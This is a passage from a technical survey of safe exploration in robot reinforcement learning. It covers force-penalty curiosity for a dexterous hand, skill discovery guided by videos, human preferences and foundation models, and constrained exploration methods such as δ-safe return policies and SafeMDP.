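$$r_{\text{surprise}} = \begin{cases} a'\,(S - r_{\text{impact}}) & \text{if } r_{\text{impact}} < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here a′ is a second acceptability curve, close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Adding the penalty and the bonus gives

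$$r_{\text{impact}} + r_{\text{surprise}} = a' S + (1-a')\, r_{\text{impact}}$$

A light touch earns the reward for surprise with almost no penalty, while a hard hit gets the penalty and almost no reward for surprise. Moving through the air earns nothing.

The table scores four policies over five steps, without discounting. The surprise values are invented. Under either bonus, surprise is 0.7 for each 1 N touch and 5 for a 5 N hit. Under the dynamics bonus, it is also 0.5 for each step in the air. The curve a′ has its midpoint at a penalty of 2.

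| Policy | Task only | Task and penalty | With dynamics surprise | With penalty surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves in the air | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Waves, then touches the block once with 1 N | 0 | −0.12 | 2.58 | 0.68 |
| Presses gently for five steps | 1 | 0.40 | 3.90 | 4.41 |
| Waves, then hits the block with 5 N | 1 | −3.99 | 3.01 | −3.96 |

Dynamics surprise makes a first touch worth only 0.08 more than waving, and a slightly more interesting wave would cancel that difference. It also makes hitting the block better than leaving it alone. With penalty surprise, a first touch is clearly worthwhile and a hit is still clearly bad.

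### Results in simulation and on a real hand

The experiments used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors that pull on tendons. The tendons make the hand prone to wear, which was a practical reason to be gentle with it.

To measure forces during learning, Huang and colleagues first trained simulated hands without any task reward. They recorded the hardest impact in each attempt throughout 500,000 training steps, ignoring attempts with no impact. With dynamics surprise and no penalty, the hardest impacts ranged from 5 to 15 N. Adding the penalty reduced them to between 0 and 5 N with either kind of surprise. The hand touched the block more, and gently, with penalty surprise, while with dynamics surprise it mostly explored unusual finger positions.

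In the pressing task, agents with only the task reward learned quickly but hit the block hard. Agents with the penalty alone never learned the task, nor did those with the penalty and either dynamics surprise or ICM's bonus. Agents with penalty surprise learned about as fast as those without any penalty. After training, they built up force gradually in their successful presses.

A second task used a "fragile" block that broke if an impact exceeded 3 N. Breaking it ended the episode with a penalty of 0.5, while success gave a reward of 5. This time the task reward alone failed, because the agents broke the block a few times and then avoided it. The no-contact failure can therefore occur without a force penalty, if the agent meets some other penalty before it finds the reward. Adding the impact penalty helped here, presumably because it distinguishes a touch of 1 N from one of 2.9 N before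 anything breaks. Penalty surprise again led to faster learning than dynamics surprise.

On the real hand, training lasted 25,000 steps, with three random seeds per method. Penalty surprise was again the most effective method on both tasks. Agents with ICM's bonus and agents acting at random sometimes hit the block, often with more than 5 N of force, but didn't solve the task consistently. The block was made of foam, and "breaking" it just meant that the software ended the episode.

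The evidence about safety during learning is weaker for the real hand than for the simulated one. The published comparison of impacts covers only successful attempts, so it leaves out the hits the hand learned from. The surprise bonus also started only after 8,000 steps, almost a third of the way through training, to give the predictors time to improve. Until then, the hand had only the penalty to restrain it and received no bonus for contact.

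### How close the bonus brings the hand to damage

Penalty surprise is zero unless the hand receives a penalty, so it draws the hand towards harm, but the curve a′ limits this effect. With the settings in the table and a surprise of 0.7, the sum of the penalty and bonus is positive for impacts up to about 2.4 N. Raising the surprise to 5 raises this limit only to about 2.8 N, because a′ falls steeply. Without a′, a surprise of 5 would cancel the penalty of 4.99 for hitting the block.

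The limit depends on where the designer puts the midpoint of a′. If the midpoint is at a penalty of 3 instead of 2, a surprise of 5 makes impacts of up to 3.4 N worthwhile, enough to break the fragile block. Huang and colleagues used midpoints between 1 and 2 for that block and up to 3 for the ordinary one. They note that a higher midpoint makes the task easier to learn but leads to harder impacts on average. Even a well-chosen curve discourages hard hits but doesn't prevent them, and the hand has to experience some to learn how large the penalty is.

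The bonus shrinks as the predictors improve, and it can become negative because a probability density can exceed 1. For example, if the networks predict a penalty exactly with a standard deviation of 0.1, S is about −1.4. Once the bonus is this low, the task reward has to make touching worthwhile. If the touch readings are noisy, S may stay high, which is the noisy TV problem again.

While the bonus lasts, it doesn't distinguish useful contact from pointless contact. In the example, five separate 1 N taps earn 3.4 without completing the task, and the hand can keep tapping, whereas a successful press ends the episode. *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) partly fixes this. Its method counts how often each finger has touched each region of an object and gives a bonus only when the current contact is more novel than any earlier one in the episode, so repeating the same tap earns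 nothing.

### Later work on force and curiosity

The no-contact failure has appeared again in recent robot research. Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated gripper to pick up tofu, with a penalty for stress inside it. Their main results for a cylinder of tofu were:

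| Training | Success | Peak stress (pascals) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90% | 32,879 |
| Penalty alone | 0% | – |
| Penalty and 20 human demonstrations | 97% | 17,774 |
| Penalty, after practice on a rigid object | 90% | 22,575 |

When the task was to push the tofu instead, training with the penalty alone still achieved 72% success. A real arm trained with both the penalty and demonstrations lifted a wet foam block in all ten trials and squeezed out 10% of its water, while the version trained with neither squeezed out 42%.

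Introducing the penalty gradually can also help. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes RotateIt, a method that starts with no rotation penalty and slowly increases it. When the penalty was in place from the beginning, the hand learned only to hold the object still.

Recent work also supports basing curiosity bonuses on touch, but it does not show that this makes contact gentle. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulated gripper when an ensemble of models gave differing predictions of its next touch readings. It grasped objects more often than grippers whose curiosity bonus used only vision. But they did not limit the force, and acknowledge that seeking contact does not by itself keep forces safe. Liu and colleagues argue that surprise about force is too noisy for hands with many fingers, and that Huang's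 signal is too coarse to guide individual fingers. Their contact counts outperformed a force-prediction bonus on seven simulated tasks, but they did not test against penalty-based surprise or measure damage. The evidence that curiosity about a penalty produces gentle contact therefore still comes mainly from experiments with one hand and one block.

Many robot researchers now limit force without using curiosity. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, penalise only the force above a threshold:

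$$r_{\text{force}} = -\beta \max\big(0,\; \|F\| - F_{\text{limit}}\big)$$

A light first touch doesn't lower the reward, because the penalty applies only above the threshold. Noseworthy and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and then tested it on a real arm inserting an 8 mm peg. It succeeded in 84% of 45 trials, compared with 64% and 71% for two versions trained without the force penalty. Its average force was 5.5 N, compared with 6.9 N for the 64% version, but its peak force was slightly higher, at 12.8 N against 11.9 N. *HiFun* (2026) instead rewards touching. The reward grows with each finger's force up to a maximum, and force beyond that adds nothing.

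Some researchers avoid reinforcement learning on the robot because its early exploration can damage the hardware. In *PlayPolicy*, He, Dou and colleagues (2026) trained a hand to imitate minutes of human play, let it play by itself to collect more data, and used the data to train a model for planning. The human play demonstrated which contacts were safe, so nobody had to specify them. The real hand then turned a cube to within 0.6 radians of a requested orientation in 90% of trials.

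### Rare, delayed and unsensed harm

A measured penalty can't deter harm that the measurement misses. A cup may survive a thousand light touches and crack at the next without any warning in the force readings. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example of how relying on a learned cost model can fail. One action has reward 0 and cost 0, the other has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is 0. If the model's training data included no examples of the harm, it predicts zero cost for both actions, and the agent picks the harmful one for its higher reward. Raising the Lagrange multiplier on cost doesn't help, because both predicted costs are zero.

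The method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores dangerous states and adds a penalty when the agent comes near them again. This reduces safety violations during training, but the agent must first encounter the danger.

Wear is a harder problem because the damage builds up over many impacts that each seem harmless. Penalty surprise could increase wear by encouraging more contact. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, examined a related problem by simulating the knees of 2,000 floor layers. The simulated workers feel pain only while doing the harmful work, so those who forget the pain return to that work when it fades. Feeling and remembering pain extended the average working life from age 55.2 to 59.6, while pain without memory added only about one year.

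The hand can also do damage while incurring little penalty. Impact is the increase in force per step, so one fingertip can crush a ripe fruit by building up to 20 N in steps of 0.1 N over ten seconds, for a total penalty of 0.44. Huang and colleagues suggest penalising total force as well. They had sensors only on the fingertips, which would not detect a blow from the wrist. *TACTIC* (2026) addresses that gap with touch sensing along the whole arm and a penalty for predicted forces above a safety threshold.

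Neither change would protect a vase near the edge of a shelf. A push of 1 N may be enough to tip it over, and the robot would receive a penalty of 0.12 for the touch and a larger bonus for the unexpected result. The vase would break when it hit the floor, where the robot has no sensor to measure the force.

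## Skill discovery guided by videos, preferences and foundation models

A person watching a video would notice a broken vase that force sensors miss. Several recent methods use this kind of judgement to decide which changes should earn a bonus. They come from research on skill discovery, in which an agent learns many distinguishable behaviours without a task reward and can reuse them for later tasks.

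### Why diversity leads to rolling

In skill discovery, the policy receives an extra input z, a list of numbers that selects a skill. The robot gets a random z at the start of each episode, and training rewards it for behaving differently when z is different. Early methods maximised the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how well an observer could guess z from the states the robot visits. A robot can make its skills easy to tell apart just by standing still in slightly different poses, so distance-maximising methods reward movement instead:

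$$r = \big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\| \le d(x,y)$$

The reward is large if a step moves the embedding far in the direction of z. Unlike RIDE, these methods train φ to increase the reward, and the distance function d prevents φ from increasing it just by spreading all states apart. In METRA (2023), the usual starting point for later work, d is the number of steps between two states, so one step can move the embedding by at most 1. Flicking the lamp on and off earns nothing overall, apart from the effect of discounting, because the second flick moves the embedding back.

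METRA's formula doesn't depend on how the robot gets from place to place. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that METRA taught a simulated four-legged robot mainly to roll, which covers ground and probably takes less coordination than running. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) tested METRA on a simulated two-legged "cheetah", which flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. METRA also sends the robot into hazardous areas, because they contain more states to cover.

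### Eight videos as a distance function

DoDont, the method of Kim and colleagues, replaces METRA's distance with a network trained on videos:

1. The designer collects a few videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The paper's abstract puts the number at fewer than eight, but the standard set-up uses exactly eight, four of each kind.
2. Each pair of consecutive frames gets the label y = 1 if it comes from a wanted video and y = 0 otherwise. A network p̂ learns to predict the label by minimising −[y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)].
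3. The network's weights are then frozen, and its output becomes the distance function: ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ p̂(s, s′).
4. The robot repeatedly draws a random z and acts. The algorithm updates φ, a Lagrange multiplier for the limit on φ, and the policy.

In this form, the videos influence the policy only after φ has learned to respect the limit. Kim and colleagues therefore move the score into the reward and restore METRA's limit of 1:

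$$r = \hat p(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\| \le 1$$

This adds one line of code to METRA. The derivation rescales φ by the score, which is exact only if the score stays the same from one step to the next. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, describe the two versions as nearly equivalent, but the difference could matter for a robot that goes back and forth. If it runs forward one unit with a score of 1 and rolls back with a score of 0, it earns 1 on the way out and loses nothing on the way back, so it could collect reward indefinitely without getting anywhere. Kim and colleagues don't report such loops.

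Some invented numbers show what the score does to a large but unwanted change. Suppose that, for a particular skill, opening the door moves the embedding by 0.6 in the direction of z and breaking the vase moves it by 0.9. The table compares multiplying by the score with adding the score at two different weights:

| Event | Movement | Score | Multiplied | Added, weight 0.2 | Added, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
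| Opens the door | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 2.50 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.904 | 0.94 |
| Stands still in an approved pose | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.90 |

Multiplying cuts the reward for the vase to about a thirtieth of the reward for the door. Adding with a small weight still rewards the vase more than the door, while adding with a large weight gives the robot a high reward for standing still. In a test on the cheetah, none of the additive versions performed as well as multiplication, although Kim and colleagues think careful tuning might make them perform as well.

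A score between 0 and 1 can remove a reward but can't turn it into a penalty. It also applies to only one step at a time. If the vase is in the way and the robot breaks it, the robot loses one step's reward out of an episode of several hundred steps. It loses much more by rolling over or staying in a hazardous area, because the low scores continue until it gets up or leaves.

### What the videos taught

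Given videos of running as the wanted behaviour and random movement as the unwanted behaviour, the four-legged robot learned to run upright. The running videos covered only a few directions, but the robot learned to run in every direction. One video of each kind was enough for it to learn to run. When Kim and colleagues raised every score below 0.5 to 0.5, so that the method encouraged wanted behaviour but no longer discouraged unwanted behaviour, learning took much longer.

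One test of DoDont treated the left half of the world as dangerous and used videos of robots moving left and right. DoDont covered the right half and mostly avoided the left, but a hand-written score of 1 for the right and 0 for the left worked even better. Videos were more useful for posture, where a hand-written reward for running minus a penalty for flipping failed on the cheetah because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty.

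The videos took more work to obtain than one would expect from their number. For the running tasks, the researchers first trained expert agents on the true task reward for more than two million steps, then filmed them. In a simulated kitchen, where DoDont completed more tasks than METRA, they used an entire existing data set as the examples of desired behavior. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that videos of the same robot in the same surroundings are hard to get in practice.

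### Asking people which behaviour they prefer

A fixed set of videos can't cover what the robot discovers later. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, collect judgements during training instead. Their method, HaSD, shows a person two short recordings σ¹ and σ² and asks which is better. A reward model r̂ learns to predict the answers:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}}$$

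If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for one recording and 0 for the other, the model expects the person to choose the better one 88% of the time. HaSD then adds the learned reward to a distance-maximising reward, with a weight α:

$$r = \alpha\,\hat r(s,a) + \big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

The comparisons cover the robot's whole path. An earlier method by the same researchers compared only destinations, and its agent reached some approved places by unapproved routes.

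Most of the experiments used simulated preferences computed from a hidden reward. In a round room with four hazardous areas, a controller combined the finished skills to reach random goals, with no information about the hazards:

| Skills | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-maximising, no feedback (LSD) | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity (SMERL) | 68.9% | 3.9 |
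| Mutual information, no feedback (DIAYN) | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD nearly halved the damage with almost no loss of usefulness, but its skills still led through hazards fairly often. In a more realistic hazard room, it balanced usefulness and damage better than LSD for two of the five simulated robots. The other three covered little ground under LSD, so they caused little damage and HaSD had to rely mostly on the preferences.

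In the pushing room, which contained a box, the simulated person preferred recordings in which the box travelled far. With every robot, HaSD moved the box to more parts of the room than LSD did. Here the preferences identified a useful change instead of a dangerous one, so the same mechanism can handle distractions as well as side effects.

The reward model needs many answers. With only 40, HaSD did no better at avoiding hazards than LSD. The researchers also gave 1,400 answers themselves in an hour and trained a reward model on them. Skills trained with this model were similar in quality to those trained with the hidden reward, though the results were noisier.

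### Reversing the sign

The weight α sets the balance between following preferences and exploring widely. Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a policy that takes α as an input, using values from 0 to 1, so that a user can choose the balance after training. The policy handled new values within that range but not outside it.

They warn that α must never be negative during training, because the agent then discovers skills contrary to human values. With α = −0.2, for example, a step that people rate at −5 adds 1 to the reward. A reward model that has learned where the hazards are can therefore guide a robot into them as effectively as around them.

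Multiplying DoDont's reward by a negative number doesn't cause this damage. Since z is random and every direction is equally likely, the robot only moves in the opposite direction for each z and still prefers steps with high scores. Swapping the wanted and unwanted videos would cause the damage.

### Naming behaviours instead of comparing them

Comparisons work poorly when a robot needs to learn several kinds of behaviour, because someone who prefers running to jumping may still want both. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask a person to label each recording with the behaviour it shows or as irrelevant. If half of all recordings are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over four wanted behaviours, their analysis implies that a label is informative half the time, and a comparison about one chosen behaviour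 about 11% of the time. With sixteen behaviours, the figure for comparisons falls to 3%.

The method, SRSD, collects labels in scheduled sessions, up to a fixed number, rather than when the robot seems to need help. It also selects which recordings to show for labelling. With random selection, only 2% of the labels would have gone to wanted behaviours for a simulated hopping robot. SRSD's selection raised the share above half for every robot. With as few as 40 labels, the untuned skills still beat those of a method without feedback. Wrong labels did little harm at a rate of 10% but a lot at 50%.

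SRSD's cheetah was supposed to learn backflips, among other behaviours, while DoDont's cheetah learned to avoid them. The movement alone therefore doesn't show whether a backflip is a skill or an accident. SRSD also labels both pointless and harmful behaviour "irrelevant".

COLLIE, the method of Luan and colleagues, separates them by asking for labels of bad, neutral or good. It doesn't train a network to predict the labels, since such a network can overfit when there are few of them. Instead it measures how far a state is, in the skill embedding, from the nearest state with each label:

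$$w(s) = \frac{0\cdot e^{-d_{\text{bad}}} + 1\cdot e^{-d_{\text{neutral}}} + 2\cdot e^{-d_{\text{good}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{bad}}} + e^{-d_{\text{neutral}}} + e^{-d_{\text{good}}}}$$

The weight w multiplies the skill reward. The paper reports that with a few labels, the method approached the results of perfect guidance. But the method assumes that consecutive states are usually about equally good, which is wrong when a vase breaks. The whole and the broken vase are one step apart, so their embeddings differ by at most 1. If a person has labelled one good and the other bad, and no neutral label is nearby, the weight falls only from 1.46 to 0.54 when the vase breaks. Breaking the vase may still earn a substantial reward if it moves the embedding further than an ordinary step does.

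### Scores from foundation models

Foundation models are large models trained on broad collections of text or images, so they may recognise a fallen robot without any labels from its owner. Yang and colleagues use them in a method called FoG. Like DoDont, FoG multiplies METRA's reward by a score, but the score f depends on the state the robot reaches:

$$r = f(s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

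The score f is 1 for a desirable state and lower, usually 0, for an undesirable one. If the robot has numerical readings, ChatGPT or Claude writes f once as a short program. For the cheetah, the program checks whether the body has tilted by more than 90 degrees, much like the symbolic descriptions suggested in the RIDE paper. If the robot has camera images, CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, compares each image with two sentences, such as "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally".

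Scoring states works better for the vase than scoring steps, because the robot gets no reward for any further step as long as CLIP detects the shards. But the robot can start getting reward again by leaving the room.

In tests with camera images, the cheetah flipped least with FoG among the methods that learned to move around, while with DoDont it flipped in more than 35% of episodes. FoG also taught a simulated humanoid to move in a "twisted" posture, which would be hard to define in a formula. Human participants judged FoG's videos more twisted 90% of the time. In tests with hazardous areas, a hand-written score again did best.

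CLIP's scores are too noisy to be the only reward, and an agent trained on them alone learned static poses. The scores can still suppress exploration when they are used to multiply another reward. A four-legged robot trained not to flip stayed near its starting point when bad states scored 0, and it flipped in somewhat under 20% of episodes. Raising the score for bad states to 0.1 eliminated the flips and let the robot cover much more ground. A robot that earns nothing in a bad state has no incentive to move through it to a better one.

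Adding a second requirement made this worse. When the cheetah had to stay upright and also avoid the right side, it learned only to stay upright. A state had to pass both tests to score 1, so each additional requirement left fewer rewarded states.

Designers can get the sign wrong here too. In one example in the appendix, the researchers ask for a program that returns 1 if the cheetah has flipped over. A designer has to reverse this output before using it as the score, and would otherwise reward only upside-down movement.

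### Asking what is interesting

Foundation models can also suggest what to explore. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods from 2023. ELLM prompts a language model to propose sensible goals from a text description of the agent's situation. OMNI uses a language model to choose tasks that are both learnable and interesting. Motif has a language model compare pairs of event descriptions from the game NetHack and trains a reward on its preferences. Like RIDE, Motif scales the reward down by an episodic count, in this case of events.

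These methods need text descriptions, ready-made high-level actions or large existing data sets, which robots rarely have. SENSEI works from images. It shows GPT-4 pairs of pictures, asks which is more interesting, and trains a reward r_sem on the answers. The agent adds a bonus r_dis for disagreement among its prediction models:

$$r = r_{\text{sem}} + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

The weight β increases once the agent reaches a sufficiently interesting state, so the agent first goes to a key and then tries new actions there. In small dungeon games and on a simulated desk, the reward peaked when the agent picked up a key or opened a drawer. The agent also interacted more with useful objects than one driven by disagreement alone.

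This helps with distractions such as random pictures, but an interesting change isn't necessarily a good one. GPT-4 might well choose a picture of a smashed vase over one of a vase on a shelf. Sancaktar and colleagues expect language models to reflect human ideas of what is interesting, but *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a difference in the goals that people and models choose.

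Two methods from 2026 apply related ideas to language models themselves. *ExTra* (2026) rewards an answer for being unlike earlier ones, but only if it is correct:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \big(1 - \text{highest similarity to an earlier answer}\big)$$

A correct answer with a highest similarity of 0.8 earns a bonus of 0.2, and a wrong one earns nothing, however original it is. Like FoG's score of 0 or 1, this correctness test removes the reward for useless novelty. It also prevents the bonus from helping to find the first correct answer, so *ExTra* has a separate procedure for hard questions. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) argues that language models used as judges improve an agent's understanding of the world only in states it has already visited. Its method adds curiosity to make the agent look for evidence against its own beliefs.

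### A limit instead of a weight

All the scores and preferences so far change how much a harmful step earns. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, set a separate limit on harm and trained a real four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, for five hours. Their method, URSA, defines a skill as average behaviour, such as the share of time each foot touches the ground. For each skill z, it looks for

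$$\max_\pi V(s,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|(1-\gamma)\psi(s,z) - z\| \le \delta \;\;\text{and}\;\; C(s,z) \le 0$$

V is the expected return from a reward for moving forward steadily. The term (1 − γ)ψ estimates the robot's average behaviour, which has to stay close to z. C is the expected total of a cost that is positive whenever the robot leaves a set of safe postures. The designer defines the cost and the safe set by hand. URSA learns to predict C and stores only behaviour from safe states as targets for new skills.

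Two Lagrange multipliers, λ₁ for the skill and λ₂ for safety, control what the policy learns:

$$J = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)V - \lambda_1(1-\lambda_2)\big(\|(1-\gamma)\psi - z\| - \delta\big) - \lambda_2 C$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. When λ₂ reaches 1, only the cost remains, so no amount of speed or variety can compensate for a fall. A score that multiplies the reward gives no such assurance. DoDont's score of 0.02 is effective because METRA limits each step's movement to 1, but with an unlimited distance measure, a movement of 50 would still earn 1. (DoDont's original formula also contains a constraint, but it limits the embedding, not the amount of harm.)

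The constraint has its own weakness, because C adds up costs over time. If each safe, upright step counted as −0.1 and each fallen step as +1, ten upright steps would cancel out one fallen step. Setting the cost of safe states to exactly zero would prevent this.

In simulation, URSA covered about four times as many combinations of joint angles as the methods it was compared with. On the real robot, it beat them after three of five kinds of damage to the legs, with two training runs per method. The main results don't count falls during training, and a person still had to bring the robot back whenever it left its area. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) avoids early mistakes on real hardware by learning skills entirely in simulation and then transferring them to a four-legged robot. The paper notes that efforts to make skill discovery safer often make the skills less diverse or are hard to scale.

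### Harm missing from the examples

A learned score can be badly wrong about something absent from its training data. If none of DoDont's eight videos includes a vase, the network might assign a score of 0.5 to breaking one. In the earlier example, the robot would then receive a reward of 0.45 for breaking the vase, not much less than the 0.57 for opening the door.

High accuracy on the training videos doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the intended feature. Yang and colleagues trained DoDont's network until it classified more than 97% of its examples correctly, but it had learned to recognise the colour of the ground instead of the robot's posture. It gave high scores to flips that weren't in its training examples, and the cheetah kept flipping. Kim and colleagues had anticipated this shortcut. In their own posture tests, they used videos with a plain floor and gave the policy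 joint readings instead of images.

Feedback during training can correct such mistakes, but usually only after the robot has made them. HaSD starts collecting preferences after 30,000 steps in the round room and 150,000 in the more realistic ones, because early behaviour is too incoherent to compare. SENSEI explores without guidance for between 500,000 and a million steps to collect its first pictures. A household robot could break many vases in that time. DoDont's videos can guide the robot away from breaking vases from the first step, but someone must already have filmed a vase being broken.

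## Exploring under an explicit safety constraint

Safe exploration methods limit harm with a constraint that applies while the robot is learning, and the exploration bonus only affects the choice among plans that satisfy it. Like DoDont, these methods need some knowledge of what is safe before the robot starts.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) begin *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* by noting that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other. If this holds, no mistake is permanent, and the agent can head for whatever it has seen least. It doesn't hold for a model helicopter, which can't take off again after a crash.

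Their replacement works as if somebody might call the agent home at any time. A policy is δ-safe if the agent can then get back to its home state with probability at least δ. The call comes at a random step, and the probability also covers chance in the environment and the agent's own uncertainty about how the environment works. The agent solves

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{out}}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t + \xi_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\pi_{\text{back}}} P(\text{gets home after the call}) \ge \delta$$

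where ξ can be almost any exploration bonus.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that marking individual states as safe or unsafe isn't enough, because a risky step may be acceptable once but not if a policy keeps repeating it. Their constraint requires a single return policy that is likely enough to work, because a way back can exist without the agent knowing it. In one of their examples, the way home leads through one of two states, and the agent doesn't know which.

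Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to check. They replace the agent's many possible worlds with one average world, and subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. If the agent believes that a move works with probability p, and the move either always works or never does, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 for a certain move and 0.5 for a complete guess. The algorithm then has two steps:

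1. *Find the best way back.* For every state s, it computes the return policy with the highest penalised chance of reaching home. That chance, v(s), is a lower bound on the true one.
2. *Explore under the constraint.* It finds the policy that collects the most reward and bonus while satisfying

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t) - \gamma\,\text{penalty}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \ge \delta$$

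The factor 1 − γ is the chance that the call comes at any given step. A plan that stays where v = 1 and takes no uncertain moves scores 1, while a plan that soon moves to a state with v = 0.7 and stays there scores about 0.7. Setting δ = 0.9 would rule out the second plan. The agent repeats both steps after every move, because each move may reveal something new.

In their grid world, every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, so a deep hole is a trap. When it reaches a square, it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares, and its bonus grows with the number of unknown squares a move would reveal. On one map, there is much more to discover in the east. One of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back, so going east is safe with probability 0.8. With δ = 1, the agent never goes east, despite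 the much higher bonuses there. It goes east only if δ is low enough, and δ has to be lower than 0.8 because the approximation doubles the estimated risk from 20% to 40%.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a real height map of Mars, covering 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

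| Required chance of return, δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

With δ = 1, the rover could not explore at all. Relaxing the constraint from 0.98 to 0.70 increased exploration almost fivefold, but without the constraint the rover explored less than at any setting in that range because it soon got stuck in a crater. A simpler constraint, which used the average world without the uncertainty penalty, did as badly as no constraint, even at 0.98. These figures come from one stretch of terrain, but the constraint also increased the share of squares explored in randomly generated grid worlds.

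The constraint protects only what the state describes. On this map a state is a square of ground, so a rover that crushes an instrument and drives home has satisfied the constraint. If the state included the instrument, a strict setting would prevent the rover from crushing it, but would also forbid useful irreversible steps, as the veto based on learned reversibility does.

### Growing the set of known safe states

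A rover can also damage itself on a slope from which it could still get home. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds a separate safety score, which must stay above a threshold h at every step. The agent doesn't know the scores in advance and can only measure them, with some noise, in states it visits. It starts in a small set of states known to be safe.

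Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the score changes smoothly from place to place. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values between measurements, gives each state an estimated score with a margin of error. If l(s) is the lower end of the margin and the score can change by at most L per metre, then a state s′ at distance d(s, s′) is safe when

$$l(s) - L \cdot d(s,s') \ge h$$

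Suppose the threshold is 0, the score at the robot's position is 3 ± 2, and L is 0.5. The lower end is 1, so everything within 2 metres is safe. If a new measurement showed that the score was 5, the safe distance would grow to 10 metres. The robot's position is therefore an *expander*, a safe state where a good measurement could enlarge the safe set. SafeMDP sends the robot to the expander with the widest margin of error, along the shortest safe path. Before it adds a state to those the robot may visit, it checks that the robot can reach the state safely and return.

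Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the robot never visits an unsafe state. They also prove that it eventually identifies all the states it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The safety guarantee is stronger than a limit on the risk of each plan, because small risks accumulate. If each of 100 plans carried an independent 2% risk of getting stuck, the robot would have only a 13% chance of never getting stuck.

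The proof requires wide margins, which make the robot very cautious. In the experiments, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins, meant to ensure safety at each measurement rather than over the whole run. By their formula, the lower end was only 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate, and a normally distributed value falls below that about 8% of the time. Even so, their simulated rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable part of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars without an unsafe action. Without the check for a way back, it soon ran out of safe paths to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. When it ignored expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

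SafeMDP explores to learn which areas are safe, whether or not the task needs them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a second stage. The agent first expands the safe set in the same way, then looks for task reward inside it, with a bonus for places where the reward is still uncertain.

The algorithm also lets the agent stop expanding the safe set early. It keeps a pessimistic set of states that are almost certainly safe and an optimistic set of states that might turn out to be safe. It assumes the highest plausible reward in states that only might be safe, and the lowest plausible reward in states already known to be safe. If the best plan under these assumptions still stays among the known safe states, expanding further isn't worthwhile. A more practical version also accounts for how likely each uncertain state is to be safe.

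On another simulated Mars map, with randomly generated rewards, no method took an unsafe action, but their rewards differed widely:

| Method | Reward, as a share of what full knowledge would earn |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |
| Full expansion, then reward | 0.49 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method that seeks reward while expanding | 0.59 |
| Expansion with early stopping | 0.78 |
| Early stopping, practical version | 0.81 |

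The early stopping rule is one of the few parts of these methods that takes into account whether exploration is useful. If an unexplored room could not contain enough reward to justify a visit, the robot doesn't need to check whether the room is safe.

### SOOPER and its fallback policy

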